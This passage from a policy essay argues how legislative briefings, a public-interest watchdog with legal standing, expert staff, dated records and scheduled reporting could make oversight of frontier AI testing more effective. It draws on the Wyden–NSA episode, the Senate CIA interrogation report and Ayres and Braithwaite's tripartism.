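The committee's reassurance is worth much less if the public can't tell whether its members work hard, which supports Sagar's view. A warning keeps its full value because an idle committee never issues one. Briefings are therefore more useful for warning the public than for reassuring it, provided members are free to say that something is wrong. But warnings would also be less reliable if a partisan committee attacked a sound overseer.

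Ron Wyden's experience shows how little a warning can achieve without details. As a member of the Senate intelligence committee, he knew that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. In May 2011 he told the Senate that people would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned of the interpretation. He couldn't say what it was, and Congress renewed that part of the act the same week. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was wrong but didn't correct it in public. Three months later, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection.

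Wyden did have legal protection, because the Constitution shields members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But the Senate can punish its own members, for example by removing them from a committee, and a member who discloses classified information may lose access to more of it.

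Private oversight also had a success in the same period. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall said they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that a separate programme, which collected records of Americans' emails in bulk, was useful. According to the senators, officials couldn't provide any and shut the programme down that year. The public learned of this only because of Snowden's disclosures. Other such successes may still be secret, so the known cases probably make briefings look less effective than they are.

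The Senate's investigation of CIA interrogation achieved much more. In 2002 the agency told only the intelligence committee's chair and vice chair about its harsh methods, and it did not brief the full committee until September 2006, hours before President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. The committee began its investigation in 2009. Its staff worked through more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of over 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014.

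The investigators found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongfully, and had given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The next year Congress limited interrogators across the government to the methods in the Army Field Manual.

The investigation also had serious limits. President Obama had banned the methods in January 2009, so the report helped prevent their return but didn't end them. CIA staff improperly searched computer files that the committee's investigators were using. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the report's main conclusions, and critics objected that the staff hadn't interviewed the officers involved. The full report is still secret. The inquiry took more than five years, and a developer would replace an AI model several times during a review that long.

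The main difference between 2002 and 2014 was the committee's ability to check the CIA's claims. The two senators briefed in 2002 had to rely on what the agency told them, while the later investigators could compare its claims with its internal messages. An AI committee could likewise compare testers' notes with what their agency had told the developer and the White House, if it had people who could understand the notes. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed scientific advisers. GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, but the few people who can judge a frontier model test mostly work for the labs or the testers.

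The companies can win over legislators as well as regulators. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that favours regulation. A legislator who depends on either kind of money has a reason to read a test result selectively. Still, one company would find it harder to win over a whole committee than a small agency, because committee members represent different places and parties.

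### A public-interest group with the regulator's access

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite favoured close cooperation between regulators and firms because it solves problems faster than constant litigation. They recognised that such cooperation also makes it easier for firms to capture regulators, so they proposed bringing in a public-interest group as a reviewer, an arrangement they called tripartism.

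The group would get all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the firm. If a captured regulator ignored a violation, the group could enforce the law itself. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role, so that a group that became too comfortable could be replaced. American workplace safety law applies the idea on a small scale by letting a workers' representative accompany the government's inspector.

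For AI, the right to sue matters more than access to confidential briefings. Wyden knew about a serious problem and couldn't act on it without revealing a secret. A group with legal standing could take an unfixed fault to a judge, who could hear the case in private and order a repair without publishing the method of attack. This would work only if a law required the repair, and the voluntary American scheme imposes no such duty.

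A second watcher also makes capture harder. If the overseer and the group each have an independent 30% chance of capture, the chance that the developer has captured both is only 9%. That chance rises towards 30% if the same company can offer jobs or money to both. This is a real danger, since groups skilled enough to understand the tests, such as METR, get most of their access from the labs today. Tripartism would give them a legal right to access that the labs couldn't withdraw.

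Ayres and Braithwaite took seriously the opposite danger, that a zealous group would punish firms that were trying to cooperate. An advocacy group may raise more money by fighting a lab than by quietly helping to resolve a problem. A lab that expected this would be less candid with the government too. Members of Congress could also ask why an unelected group should see material that they can't. A legislature could address some of these problems by choosing the group itself for a fixed term and requiring it to report to a committee. The group could then supply the technical skill that legislators lack.

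### What makes briefings worth having

The reviewers need expert staff before they need more meetings. Rockefeller had the information but couldn't use it. The staff who investigated the CIA worked on it full time for years. A committee on AI would need perhaps a handful of cleared people who can read an evaluation log and recognize what the testers left out. It could borrow them from GAO or a university and bar them from taking a job at a lab soon afterwards.

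They also need records, because officials giving a verbal briefing can choose what to mention and leave little to check later. A law could require testers to keep a dated file on each model with the serious findings, the developer's response, the changes officials requested and the name of whoever closed each finding. Committee staff, GAO and the agency's inspector general could then pick files at random to review. This would have helped reviewers learn of the tester's abandoned warning even if nobody at the agency wanted to talk about it.

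Cleared legislators also need a right to publish. Under Senate rules, the intelligence committee can vote to release classified information, the president has five days to object, and the full Senate decides if he does. The House has a similar rule, but in 2018 it let the majority publish before the minority. Republicans on the House intelligence committee voted to release a memo accusing the FBI of abusing its surveillance powers, and President Trump allowed it. He at first blocked the Democrats' reply, then let a redacted version out two weeks later. A rule for AI should therefore let the minority publish an unclassified statement at the same time as the majority. It should also let any member say publicly how many serious findings remain open, without identifying the flaws.

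Finally, briefings should happen on fixed dates, whether or not anyone asks. The Pentagon already has to brief the armed services committees on its cyber operations every quarter and notify them within 48 hours of certain sensitive ones. AI testers could likewise brief committees every quarter on each model they reviewed, and notify them promptly whenever a company releases a model over the testers' objections. Each committee could announce that a session had taken place and which agencies had attended. The public would then know when a session was missed, and voters could consider that in judging the committee's work.
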